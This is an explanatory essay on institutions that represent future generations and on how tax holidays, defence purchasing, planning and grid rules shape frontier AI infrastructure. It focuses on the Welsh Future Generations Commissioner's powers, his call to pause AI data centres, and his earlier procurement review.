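# Institutions that represent future generations in AI governance

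## How tax, purchasing and infrastructure shape frontier AI, and who speaks for people not yet born

Institutions for future generations are offices, committees and legal duties meant to make governments consider the interests of people not yet born. Wales has a commissioner for this purpose, and Finland has a parliamentary committee. Hungary and Israel once had offices with stronger powers than either. The people these institutions represent, who do not include children alive today, will live with today's decisions but cannot vote on them or take part in them.

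Most institutions that represent future generations grew out of environmental policy and sustainable development. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, presents them with a different kind of problem. Where and how fast it is developed depends in large part on tax codes, purchasing rules, planning guidance and electricity policy, which governments write for many purposes and seldom think of as AI law.

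### What frontier AI needs

A company that wants to train and sell a frontier model needs advanced chips, a large and steady supply of electricity, land with a grid connection, customers, and enough capital to cover its costs before much revenue arrives. A shortage of any one of these can delay a project. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes intense competition for most of them at once. High-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, is scarce and will probably remain so until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and planning and regulatory systems are under strain from the number of applications for data centres, the large buildings full of servers that run AI models.

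Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and puts their plans for the full year at $720–740 billion. Most of the money goes to AI, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, and Microsoft is the only one of the four that still brings in more cash than it spends. The sector therefore depends on lenders and investors, and the IEA expects the pace of building to follow their view of future returns. Tax exemptions raise those returns, so tax policy can affect the speed of AI development. Supply delays can also slow building. Microsoft cut its spending plans for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

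Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The IEA projects that they will use about 950 in 2030, roughly 3% of world demand, and that consumption by AI-focused data centres will triple over the same period. That share may be manageable globally, but the load is very concentrated. By 2027, one rack of AI servers the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. The strain falls on particular grids and towns, so local planning and grid connection decisions matter a great deal.

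### A tax holiday, a defence contract and a place in the grid queue

India's budget for 2026–27 proposed a tax holiday until 31 March 2047 for foreign companies that use Indian data centres. Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty* links the measure to India's ambition to become a hub for cloud computing and AI infrastructure. Under the original terms, the government had to name each eligible foreign company in an official notification, and an Indian company had to both own and operate the data centre, according to The New Indian Express' *New tax Bill boosts data centres, electronics contract manufacturing*. Later in 2026, the lower house of parliament passed a government bill that drops the notification requirement and lets the Indian operator lease the site.

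A new definition of "specified data centre" in an Indian tax statute has the declared aim of influencing where data centres are built. A finance ministry source in Financial Express' *Tax reliefs to make India predictable place for global capital* looks forward to large "AI data cities" in India. Projects should also move faster because they will need fewer approvals. The definition has a less obvious effect on ownership, because once leasing qualifies, one firm can own the land and building, another can finance the equipment and a third can run the site. Pisal's *Data centre sector gets policy boost as LS clears taxation amendment Bill* quotes a tax lawyer who expects sale-and-leaseback deals and, in time, property trusts that hold data centres. The people who predict faster investment mostly build data centres, finance them or advise those who do, so their forecasts are better evidence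 of the direction of the effect than of its size.

Governments also shape AI by buying it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier company to put its models on classified government networks. It would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes what followed. In March 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the continued use of Claude a significant supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products out of its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. A district court in California set aside one supply-chain risk designation in August. In September a federal appeals court, applying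 a different statute, upheld the other by two votes to one, reasoning that training restrictions into a model amounts to "manipulating" it, whatever the motive.

A $200 million contract is tiny beside $720 billion of capital spending, but its conditions give it influence. The exclusion extends to every contractor's defence work, and other developers that want military customers now have a reason to leave such restrictions out of their models. The dispute therefore affects which company's systems the state relies on and what those systems will refuse to do. The statute behind the appeal court's ruling concerns federal supply-chain security and makes no special provision for frontier AI.

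Planning and grid rules more directly affect when and where data centres are built. The UK government designates AI Growth Zones, areas where AI data centres get faster planning and grid access. Computer Weekly's *UK government vows to fast-track AI growth zone planning and energy access* reports that in November 2025 ministers promised these zones priority for available grid capacity, and discounts on energy bills where new demand would relieve the regional network. They also changed planning guidance to favour AI projects, which they said would cut waits from over four years to as little as two. On the same day, they confirmed a zone in North Wales, on both sides of the Menai Strait, before any investor had agreed to build there. Wales's future generations commissioner has called for a pause on AI data centres.

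In the United States, developers who face long waits for a grid connection are planning to build their own gas-fired power stations on site. The IEA estimates that such plants could supply 15–27 gigawatts to data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, and that they need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the demand they serve to supply it reliably. Anyone reviewing a decision to delay a grid connection would therefore have to consider what the developer will do in the meantime.

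### Why the effects outlast the decisions

A child born in early 2027 will be about twenty when India's tax holiday ends. Operators replace servers every few years, but the surrounding buildings, substations and power stations, and some of the contracts, last for decades. Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*, an article in an Emirati newspaper, puts the spending commitments of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle at more than $3 trillion. About $1.3 trillion of that is for leases that have not yet begun, including some that Meta will pay for over as long as 30 years. The total is rough because the companies report their commitments differently and some of the money is for things other than data centres, such as content licences.

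A private lease binds the company that signs it, and a later parliament can repeal a tax exemption. Neither is strictly irreversible, but both are hard to undo because other people make investments that depend on them. An investor who has put up a building on the promise of tax relief until 2047 will fight its early repeal. A network company that has reinforced a line for a data centre must recover the cost from somebody, even if the site is never fully used. The IEA notes that data centre operators often request larger connections than they need at first, and that this mismatch could raise electricity prices in some places. It adds that the outcome depends on policy, and that the new demand can lower prices in systems with spare capacity.

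Another reason for concern is that very capable AI might permanently change the conditions of life, for good or ill. In *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, Jones, O'Brien and Ryan treat global catastrophic risks, especially those that arise from technology, as a question of justice between generations. Their argument is about technology in general, so it applies to a tax exemption only if the exemption affects when a powerful system appears or who controls it. Any single exemption probably has little effect. A larger effect is more plausible for many such measures combined across several large economies, but no one has measured it. The argument also applies to good effects. If AI brings forward cures for disease, people not yet born have a stake in how fast it develops.

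### The diagnosis of short-termism

Political theorists have a standard explanation for why governments give such effects too little weight. Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren observed in 1983 that representatives attend to those who can vote them in or out, and future people can do neither. *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations* (Rose, 2024) starts from that observation and from the "all-affected principle", which holds that democratic decisions should take account of the interests of everyone they affect. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) adds that political terms last three to five years, while the full costs and benefits of policies on the environment, public debt or education appear much later. A politician who spends now for a benefit in thirty years risks losing votes at the next election and will be out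 of office when the benefit comes.

Governments sometimes need to focus on the short term, as when they deal with floods and bank runs. The essay *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term* uses the term "harmful short-termism" only for cases where a focus on the present leads a government to violate its responsibilities to current and future generations. Some philosophers doubt this whole framework, arguing that present and future interests cannot be reconciled or that each generation must deal with its own problems. It is also hard to know what future people will want. Averchenkova and colleagues think it safe to assume that they will need clean air, food and water and will value security and self-determination. Future people's other wishes are uncertain, and they will disagree among themselves as people do now.

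The diagnosis only partly fits data centres. Some of their harms come early and fall on people who vote. The IEA reports growing local opposition over electricity prices and the environment, and on these issues current residents already defend interests that future residents will share. The diagnosis applies more strongly when no present group feels the loss, as with revenue that a treasury will forgo in the 2040s or a small rise in the chance of a catastrophe.

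### The kinds of body

A commissioner is an independent official, usually an expert or a former politician, who advises public bodies and reports on them. The Welsh commissioner does this under the Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015. An ombudsman also receives petitions from the public and investigates them, as Hungary's did. A parliamentary committee consists of sitting members of parliament. Finland's Committee for the Future, set up in 1993, debates the government's long-range reports, assesses new technologies and sends its views to other committees.

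An assessment duty obliges a government to write down the likely long-term effects of a law before adopting it, and it needs no new office. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill calls one version a "posterity impact statement". The law might leave it to voters to punish a government that ignores its own statement, or it might require the government to take out insurance on its riskier policies. An assessment duty can also be combined with a separate body, as in Germany, where a parliamentary council checks the sustainability assessments that ministries attach to their draft laws.

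Rose searched the world's liberal democracies and found 25 bodies that had represented future generations, 16 of which still existed. The survey excludes bodies confined to a single field, such as climate or fiscal policy. This exclusion matters for AI infrastructure because an office limited to environmental policy could comment on a data centre's emissions but not on the tax holiday that paid for it. Coverage is also patchy. The United States has never had such a body at national level, and the United Kingdom's Sustainable Development Commission closed in 2011.

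### Review inside government and standing in court

When people say that future generations should have "standing" in a decision, they can mean two things. The looser meaning is a recognised place in the process, or more precisely a right of review, which gives a body the legal right to learn of a proposed policy, obtain the papers and publish an opinion before the government decides. The other meaning is legal standing, the right to bring a case before a court, usually after the decision.

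Suppose a finance ministry is drafting a tax holiday for data centres. An office with a right of review would see the draft, ask for the estimates of lost revenue and tell parliament before the vote that the relief runs ten years too long. An office with legal standing could challenge the measure in court once it was in force, but it would have to argue that the ministry had acted unlawfully, because judicial review tests whether a public body's decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. A tax holiday that parliament has properly enacted will usually survive, even if it is unwise. A planning permission is easier to challenge, because officials must follow set procedures in granting it and may have skipped one. A body can hold either right without the other. The Welsh commissioner, for example, can formally review public bodies but has no right to take them to court.

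### From advice to veto

These bodies' powers range from advice, which a government may ignore, to a veto. No body in Rose's survey holds a permanent veto, so the table's example of a veto is John and MacAskill's proposal for an upper house that would represent future generations. The table's example for information is illustrative.

| Power | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give an opinion that the government may ignore | Luxembourg's High Council for Sustainable Development makes recommendations, and the government owes it no explanation (Rose) |
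| Obtain information | Demand papers that the government has not published | An office asks for a ministry's internal estimate of what a tax holiday will cost |
| Require a reply | Make the government answer and give reasons | Belgium's government must state its reasons when it departs from its sustainable development council's advice (Rose) |
| Delay | Hold up a bill for a limited time | Israel's former commissioner for future generations (Rose) |
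| Go to court | Ask a judge to rule on a decision's lawfulness | Hungary's former ombudsman for future generations (Rose) |
| Veto | Stop a law for good | Every law would need the consent of the proposed upper house (Global Priorities Institute) |

Rose describes a power as "hard" if it forces the government to deal visibly with what the body has said. Rights to a reasoned reply, to delay and to sue all qualify, and only four of the 25 bodies had any of them. Averchenkova and colleagues name the Welsh commissioner as the only surviving example, because Welsh public bodies must publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations and explain any they reject. By Rose's definition, the Belgian council is also a surviving example. The Welsh power has clear limits, and a person close to the office told Averchenkova and colleagues that the commissioner "doesn't have the power to stop things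 from happening".

These bodies are limited as much by when they can act as by how strong their powers are. All 25 could help set the agenda, and most had some part in how governments implemented policy, but fewer than half took part in drafting it, and only Israel's commissioner had access when policy was adopted. An opinion on a tax holiday or a grid-priority rule is late in practice if it comes after adoption, because companies can start signing leases as soon as they know the terms.

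## The Welsh commissioner's call to pause AI data centres

In November 2026 Derek Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, asked the Welsh Government to stop approving AI data centres until it had published national guidance on them. Welsh ministers control planning in Wales, so they could have agreed without consulting the UK Government. They could also ignore the request, because the law requires them to answer only one kind of recommendation from the commissioner, and this was not that kind.

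### The powers in the 2015 Act

Part 3 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* (2015), passed by the National Assembly for Wales (now the Senedd, or Welsh Parliament), created the office and set its powers. Section 18 gives the commissioner a general duty to promote the "sustainable development principle", which means meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The commissioner must act as a guardian of that ability, encourage public bodies to take more account of the long-term effects of what they do, and monitor how far they meet their "well-being objectives", the aims each body must set and publish. The Act now covers 55 public bodies, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). They include the Welsh ministers, who also appoint the commissioner.

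The obligations on a public body depend on which power the commissioner uses.

| Power | Section | What the public body must do |
|---|---|---|
| Give advice or assistance | 19 | Nothing |
| Recommend changes to Wales's well-being goals or indicators | 21 | Nothing |
| Publish a report before each Senedd election | 23 | Take the report into account when it sets or revises its well-being objectives |
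| Carry out a section 20 review | 20 and 22 | Supply relevant information, then follow the recommendations or publish its reasons for not doing so |

A section 20 review is a formal investigation of how well a public body safeguards future generations. It can cover steps the body proposes to take, so the commissioner could in principle examine a policy before ministers adopt it. The commissioner can demand information only as part of such a review, and cannot require disclosure that any law forbids. Part 3 does not require ministers to tell the commissioner that a policy is coming or to wait for a review to finish.

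The duty to respond is weaker than the office describes. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Meet the Commissioner* refers to "a duty on public bodies to follow our recommendations". Under section 22, a body must take "all reasonable steps" to follow a recommendation from a review unless it is satisfied that it has good reason not to, or decides on a different course, in which case it must publicly explain why. The office accepts that a review cannot overturn a decision already made and that the commissioner cannot intervene in planning decisions.

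Earlier section 20 reviews looked at how public bodies work, and none was about a single project. One covered public purchasing. Another, which ran from January 2022 into 2023, examined the Welsh Government and found that officials were proud of the Act but did not always apply it. The government responded with a plan to improve its procedures.

### The 2025 request for a commission on AI

Walker made 50 recommendations in his 2025 pre-election report. In recommendation 33, he asked the Welsh Government to set up a commission on AI's impact across public services, workforce planning and digital infrastructure, and to give "a clear national direction for ethical and responsible AI deployment".

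The Welsh Government, then run by Labour, replied separately to each of the 46 recommendations addressed to it and marked this one "Not applicable", saying it already had a Strategic AI Advisory Group and had helped to write ethical AI guidelines for public sector bodies. Ministers gave the same label to a proposed headline target for nature's recovery, where they preferred their own approach. In both cases the label amounted to a refusal. The answer on AI was also incomplete, because the group and the guidelines were meant to support change in public services and ministers did not address digital infrastructure.

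They had probably not been obliged to reply. Section 22 covers recommendations made in a section 20 review, and this one came in a section 23 report. One subsection refers more loosely to "a recommendation made by the Commissioner", but the rest of the section supports the narrower reading. A later obligation clearly did apply, because new Welsh ministers must take the commissioner's report into account when they publish their well-being objectives, which they have to do within six months of an election. Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, took over the government in May 2026 and inherited recommendation 33. Its ministers could meet this obligation by considering the recommendation and deciding not to follow it.

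### The call for a pause

By 2026 infrastructure was a more pressing question. *Data centres in Wales* (Woodgate, 2026), a briefing for the Senedd, puts Welsh data centre capacity in 2024 at 154 megawatts (MW), the highest in Great Britain outside London. Mansfield's *What does the data centre boom mean for Wales?* adds up the main proposals: two in Cardiff (148 MW and 150 MW) and one each in Newport (200 MW), Bridgend (about 600 MW) and Anglesey (349 MW). Together they exceed 1.4 gigawatts, more than nine times the 2024 figure. This comparison probably overstates the growth a little, because the 148 MW is the full planned size of an existing Cardiff campus, part of which the 2024 total may already include, and because developers do not build everything they propose.

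Welsh planning policy does not mention data centres, although the English and Scottish frameworks do. Welsh councils therefore have no national instruction on how much weight to give the need for data centres.

Stephen Price, in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, reports that Walker made his call as the COP31 climate conference was ending in Turkey. Walker welcomed "responsible innovation and investment" but argued that Wales should not decide on major data centres before it understood the long-term consequences and had involved the communities affected. He asked for:

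- guidance on how to apply the 2015 Act to AI infrastructure
- published assessments of the effects on equality, water, energy, land, wildlife and local infrastructure
- an account of the cumulative effects on climate and resources across Wales
- measures to secure good jobs, skills and work for local suppliers
- early community involvement, with transparency and public accountability
- coordination of data centres with renewable energy, the grid and net-zero plans
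- measures to share the benefits widely and reduce inequality
- planning that stops data centres from competing with the needs of residents, public services and future generations
- a study of how communities could use the waste heat

Walker also published a poll by Beaufort Research, in which 66% of people in Wales were worried about what AI data centres would do to water, energy and other natural resources (29% very concerned and 37% fairly concerned). The poll is good evidence of worry about resources, but it does not show that two-thirds of people want a pause. In a UK survey that Woodgate cites, four in ten respondents said they would find more data centres in their local area unacceptable. The questions and populations differ, but it seems likely that many people who worry about data centres would still accept one in their area.

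The government replied that it was developing a planning policy for data centres and would publish an update with the key principles before the end of the year. It added that existing planning and environmental rules already contained "robust checks and balances". It did not commit to a pause in the meantime. Walker had made his request outside any section 20 review, so he could not require ministers to give reasons.

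The promised policy may not give him what he wants either. Ministers in London changed English planning guidance to favour AI projects, and Welsh guidance could also make approval easier. The content of the guidance will probably matter more to future generations than a few months' delay.

### A new proposal at Nant Helen

On 2 December Adam Price, the Welsh enterprise minister, suspended investment in a rail testing centre planned for the former Nant Helen opencast mine, north of Neath. Shipton, in *Welsh Government suspends investment in rail testing centre*, reports that the project had £77.4 million in public backing but had failed to attract private money. Price said talks with a private investor about an energy park and data centre on the site were "progressing positively", and he expected the plans to address common concerns about data centres. Liberal Democrat politicians objected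 that a centre of up to 350 MW would strain the grid and water supplies while offering few permanent jobs. A 350 MW centre would have more than twice the combined capacity of all the data centres in Wales in 2024.

The idea behind the announcement was older than Walker's call, although the timing makes it look like a rebuff to him. The company behind the rail project began looking for a data centre partner in September 2025, according to DCNN's *GCRE extends Energy and Data Centre Partner opportunity*. Even if the government had accepted the pause, it could have continued talks with an investor, because such talks are not a planning approval.

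Ministers have several roles in this project. Mansfield, in *Decision looms over rail testing centre as £330m investment remains unsecured*, explains that the Welsh Government wholly owns the company and that ministers must consent to any contract with a data centre partner. The same government is writing the planning policy for data centres. Scrutiny has begun within the governing party, Plaid Cymru. Peters (2026), in *Onllwyn public meeting called over data centre plan for rail site*, reported on 4 December that Rebeca Phillips, one of the party's Senedd members, had called a public meeting about the proposal.

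Walker has a stronger tool than a public appeal. A section 20 review could cover the ministers' part in the project, if they are pursuing it as a step towards their well-being objectives. The review would entitle him to relevant papers and a published response, but ministers could still sign a contract before he finished it.

### How ministers halted the Cardiff application

Ministers had already intervened against one data centre before Walker spoke. In January 2026 the developer Curtis Hall applied to build on the Cardiff East park-and-ride site, which provides parking for the University Hospital of Wales. Thousands of residents objected, and almost 3,000 people signed a petition asking ministers to step in. On 24 August the government issued a holding direction. This stopped Cardiff Council from granting permission while ministers considered whether to decide the case themselves (Molloy,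 2026, *Data centre plans put on hold as ministers intervene*). The council could still process or refuse the application.

On 11 November, less than 24 hours before the council's planning committee was due to meet, ministers "called in" the application, taking the decision away from the council. Council officers had recommended approval. The government cited possible conflict with national policy on transport, energy and flood risk, the scale of the environmental impact, and controversy well beyond the immediate area (Shipton, 2026, *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*). The developer might have powered the site with gas until it obtained a grid connection. The council also owned the land and had agreed to sell it to Curtis Hall, so the local councillor Joe Carter doubted that it could judge the plan independently. A similar doubt applies to ministers at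 Nant Helen.

After the call-in, planning inspectors will assess the scheme and ministers will then decide the outcome, Shipton reports in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*. A letter from ministers had already kept the council from approving the scheme for 11 weeks, and the call-in extended the wait. The commissioner has no power to stop a council from approving a scheme or to call one in. Carter argued that the plan went against the 2015 Act, but the reported reasons for the call-in do not include the Act. Walker's public appeal came too late to have influenced the call-in, and the campaign by residents and councillors is the more obvious explanation.

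The case also shows that ministers can already do much of what Walker wants. They could in effect impose a pause by issuing holding directions on the other pending applications.

### What London decides

The Welsh Government has powers over planning, the environment and economic development. The UK government keeps control of energy, telecommunications and national security. Responsibility for water is split between the two in complicated ways.

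The UK government therefore designated the AI Growth Zone in North Wales and a second one along the M4 motorway from Newport to Bridgend. It also controls their grid priority and electricity discounts. Each zone receives £5 million for skills and for helping local businesses adopt AI. Mansfield reports that the southern zone alone could need more than one gigawatt of power by the early 2030s, or about 13% of Wales's generating capacity in 2024.

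The 2015 Act does not cover these decisions because the National Assembly for Wales included no UK department in the list of public bodies bound by it. Walker can review how Welsh ministers respond to a growth zone, but not the decision to create one or move it up the grid queue. UK government decisions also influence Welsh planning. The government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and Cardiff Council's planning reports cited that status when assessing a data centre at Rover Way, which was approved in March 2026.

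The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has refused a moratorium on data centres. James's *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres* reports his reply to an MP from the north-east of England who had asked for one. Burnham argued that a data centre can be a "magnet" for other investment, and said that councils in growth zones will keep the growth in their business rates. His refusal does not bind Welsh ministers, who could still pause approvals in Wales. But it makes a Welsh pause more likely to drive investment away, because a developer blocked in Newport can look for a site in England.

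### The case against a pause

The UK government expects the South Wales zone to attract about £10 billion of investment. It has suggested that the zones could support around 3,400 jobs in the north and at least 5,000 in the south. If developers built elsewhere, Wales would lose this investment and these jobs, and the data centres would use just as much electricity. The previous Welsh Government also argued that data centres would bring new grid infrastructure that Wales would otherwise not get "for many years if at all". If that is right, a long pause might hold back the renewable energy projects that Walker wants to speed up, since they need grid connections too.

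The employment figures are the weakest part of this case. They include construction work, but a finished data centre is highly automated and needs few permanent staff. Woodgate's briefing also cites research by a Scottish countryside charity, which drew on American evidence that such projects may create fewer jobs than their promoters claim. The Welsh enterprise minister, who shares some of this doubt, has told the Senedd that Wales does not "just want to host hard infrastructure" and should benefit from it. Walker's requests on jobs and shared benefits are similar. The government could accept most of the nine requests and still refuse the pause.

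The cost of a pause depends mainly on its length. A few months is short compared with the decades a data centre will stand. But Walker proposed no end date, only the condition that "clear national guidance" should be in place, and a government can take years to agree on planning policy. Investors cannot easily plan around an open-ended delay, so a fixed limit would have met much of this objection.

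### What the computing is used for

Walker's nine requests deal with natural resources, jobs, fairness and consultation. None concerns what companies would do with the computing power, such as whether they would train frontier models in Wales or who would control the results. If very capable AI could permanently change the conditions of life, these questions may matter more to people not yet born than a data centre's water use. They are also realistic questions for Wales. Woodgate reports that training makes up most of the work in AI data centres, and training does not need to take place near users. Recommendation 33 came closer to the subject by referring to "ethical and responsible AI deployment".

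Under the Act, if ministers support a data centre because it will make Wales more prosperous, the commissioner could reasonably ask whether they have considered what it will be used to build. One of the Act's seven well-being goals is "a globally responsible Wales", under which a nation acting to improve its own well-being should consider whether the action "may make a positive contribution to global well-being". Public bodies must set objectives that maximise their contribution to every goal, so they cannot choose prosperity and ignore the rest of the world. The sustainable development principle also refers to "future generations" without limiting them to Wales.

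Several things would limit the value of the answer. The Act binds the public body, not the company that runs the servers, and a duty to consider something is easy to meet. In a planning case, officials can weigh only planning matters, which probably do not include what the computers in a building are used for. An operator can also change that use after getting permission, and may treat the information as secret. In 2026 the European Commission removed even a requirement for data centres to report their energy efficiency and water consumption, saying the figures were commercially sensitive.

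The commissioner would have a better chance where the government is also a landlord or business partner. The Welsh Government leases 46 acres to the Vantage data centre campus in Cardiff, and a company it owns controls the Nant Helen site. Ministers could ask what a prospective tenant plans to run, and could write conditions into the lease. The commissioner could recommend this in a section 20 review, and ministers would then have to follow the recommendation or publicly explain why not. Nobody appears to have tested this reading of the Act.

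### The section 20 review of energy

In the same week as his call for a pause, Walker launched a section 20 review of energy, called Project Ynni after the Welsh word for energy. He had announced it in July, and his office gathered views over the summer before settling its focus. *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (Business News Wales, 2026) describes the review as covering how Welsh ministers and public bodies plan and deliver energy policy and infrastructure. Walker warned that Wales would miss its renewable energy targets without "drastic acceleration", and he wanted communities to own more of the projects and receive a fairer share of the benefits. *Comisiynydd Cenedlaethau’r Dyfodol yn lansio adolygiad mawr i gyflymu datblygiad ynni adnewyddadwy* (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2026) gives the review's aims as faster renewable development and the greatest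 benefit for communities.

Walker has therefore used his strongest power on energy supply, but has only made an appeal about data centres, a fast-growing source of energy demand. The two subjects overlap, because new wind and solar farms will do less to replace fossil fuels if data centres absorb their output. If the review makes recommendations about that demand, ministers would have to give him a reasoned reply, which he could not require in November. But its stated aims do not commit it to making any, and it may finish too late for some decisions. The earlier review of the Welsh Government took about a year, and the company at Nant Helen hoped to agree a contract with a data centre partner by the end of 2026.

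### The M4 relief road as a precedent

Walker has pointed to an earlier major project that a Welsh government turned down, the M4 relief road. It would have been a 14-mile, six-lane motorway across the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland south of Newport. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed it. In June 2019 Mark Drakeford, then first minister, cancelled the scheme after the government had spent more than £100 million on it. In October 2026 Walker credited the Act with "helping to protect vital natural habitats" and with sparing future generations huge costs.

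Emily Price's *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* reports that the expected cost of the M4 road had risen above £1.6 billion. That was a strong reason to cancel it, whatever the commissioner thought. Drakeford, the first minister, also concluded that the road would do irreversible damage to the Levels. But the inspector who ran the public inquiry had found that the road was in the public interest and that opponents had overstated the environmental harm. The environmental case therefore needed a first minister who gave it more weight than the inspector had, at a time when the road had become very expensive.

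Howe's objection and the Act may have helped Drakeford justify the decision and made the interests of future people harder to ignore. They are much less likely to have decided the matter. The cancellation has lasted. The Senedd voted down a Conservative motion in 2025 that might have revived the road, and the Plaid Cymru government has also ruled it out.

The precedent is even weaker for data centres because the financial incentive is reversed. Cancelling the road saved the Welsh Government a very large sum, but private companies pay for data centres, so refusing them loses that investment. At Nant Helen, the government's own company expected a substantial one-off payment from the energy and data centre deal.

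## The Welsh procurement review and government purchasing of AI

In March 2020 Sophie Howe, Wales's first future generations commissioner, opened the first section 20 review, on procurement, or how public bodies buy goods, services and building work. None of her 13 recommendations mentions AI, but a government that wants a frontier model has to buy it through much the same process. Enough time has also passed to judge what the review changed.

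### Why Howe chose procurement

Welsh public bodies were spending more than £6 billion a year on purchases, nearly a third of all devolved spending. In *The Future Generations Report 2020* (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2020), Howe expected them to spend over £60 billion in the following decade. People she consulted complained that buyers still looked for the lowest price and gave little thought to what a purchase would cost over its lifetime.

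Howe's office had already told the Welsh Government and a committee of the National Assembly that procurement policy had not kept up with the 2015 Act, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Procurement*. In September 2017 Mark Drakeford, then the finance secretary, began a review of the National Procurement Service, which arranged contracts for the Welsh public sector. Howe's office also worked with the service on new contracts for fresh food, and 80% of the suppliers on them were small or medium-sized Welsh firms. The office achieved this through advice, without a formal investigation.

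Before using her legal power, Howe studied public procurement with Cardiff University. Her staff read procurement policies, held discussions at regional events and asked all 44 public bodies then covered by the Act how they applied it. Forty-two sent information, and Howe concluded that they had no unified approach.

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales began her formal review of nine bodies on 9 March 2020. Her *Section 20 Review of procurement practices within the Welsh public sector* (2020) lists five councils (Anglesey, Bridgend, Denbighshire, Flintshire and Wrexham), the Cardiff and Vale health board, the NHS trust that hosts shared services for the Welsh health service, the National Library, and the Welsh Government, whose leadership she examined. She planned to publish in July 2020 but paused the work because of Covid-19, resumed it in October and published on 25 February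 2021.

### What the review found

Howe mainly found organisational problems. The Welsh Government had not shown clear leadership on how purchasing should serve the well-being goals, and it had not coordinated its own priorities. Public bodies lacked the staff, time and support to consider the long term, and government guidance was too complex. They therefore focused on short-term cost and following procedure. Some awarded construction and regeneration contracts without clear requirements about the well-being of present or future people.

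She also found that nobody was monitoring results. She said in *Wales' £6bn of public funds not being spent in the interest of future generations* (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2021) that for most of the money, "we simply have no idea of the outcomes". She could give figures only for individual organisations. Purchases accounted for nearly 60% of emissions at Natural Resources Wales, the environmental regulator, and 49% at the NHS shared services partnership. A company running three GP practices in Wrexham had hired an emotional well-being team and cut its referrals to other mental health organisations by 57%.

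The review is hard to evaluate because the lack of monitoring left no baseline for measuring later improvement. The amount of money involved is also uncertain. The office's press release attributes £6.3 billion of annual spending to the nine bodies, but that is close to its own total for all Welsh public bodies and probably describes the whole public sector. The Welsh Government's *Commercial and Procurement Directorate stakeholder engagement report* (2025) puts public purchasing at £10.8 billion in 2022–23, based on organisations' self-reported figures.

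### How the Welsh Government replied

All nine bodies had to publish a response, and the office encouraged them to do so within 25 working days, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Procuring well-being in Wales*. The 25 days would have ended around the start of April 2021. The Welsh Government replied no earlier than mid-June, after a Senedd election. It accepted four of the 13 recommendations outright and six in part or with an exception. For the other three, it chose an "alternative course of action" rather than explicitly rejecting them.

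Howe's main proposal was a Procurement Centre of Excellence to coordinate buying and give public bodies practical help. Ministers agreed with the aims but said they needed to understand the problem better, and offered a "Discovery Exercise" to test the idea. Four of the recommendations depended on the centre, so this decision delayed much of the programme. Howe had also asked the government to show in its annual report how its purchases and grants contributed to the well-being goals. Ministers declined, saying the detail would distract from the report's main purpose.

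In ten of the 13 replies, ministers cited a Bill they were already preparing on social partnership and procurement. Section 22 allowed that kind of answer, so the value of the replies depended heavily on what happened to the Bill.

### The 2023 Act and the review's part in it

The Bill became the *Social Partnership and Public Procurement (Wales) Act 2023* (2023). Section 24 requires public buyers to seek to improve the economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being of their areas, and to set and publish objectives for their purchasing (*Social Partnership and Public Procurement (Wales) Act 2023 Explanatory Notes*, 2023). Section 39 of the Act requires them to review in an annual report how far they took all reasonable steps to meet those objectives.

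Most of these bodies already had a general duty under the 2015 Act to buy in line with the well-being goals. The published objectives and yearly reports were the larger change, and they address Howe's complaint that nobody monitored results.

But the Welsh Government set out its proposals for reform in November 2019, four months before her review began, and they already included compulsory procurement strategies. In the memorandum it gave the Senedd with the Bill, the government mentioned her review last in a series that included a 2017 report by the Wales Audit Office and an inquiry by Assembly members, and said her analysis had "identified similar issues".

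Howe gives the review more credit. In June 2025 she told the Senedd's *Equality and Social Justice Committee* (2025) that most of her procurement recommendations had gone into the Act. That can be true even if the government would have legislated anyway, because other reviewers had recommended similar changes. Her office may have had more influence in 2016 and 2017, before it used section 20. The review probably strengthened the case for a reform already under way and may have helped keep the reporting duties in the Bill, but the evidence does not support the claim that it caused the Act.

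The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, doubts the value of section 20 reviews more generally. It told the inquiry behind the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) that the power was "rarely used" and resource-intensive, and that it was unclear whether reviews had led to any change. The committee, however, called reviews an effective way to hold public bodies to account. A review can hold ministers to account by making them explain themselves in public without changing what they buy.

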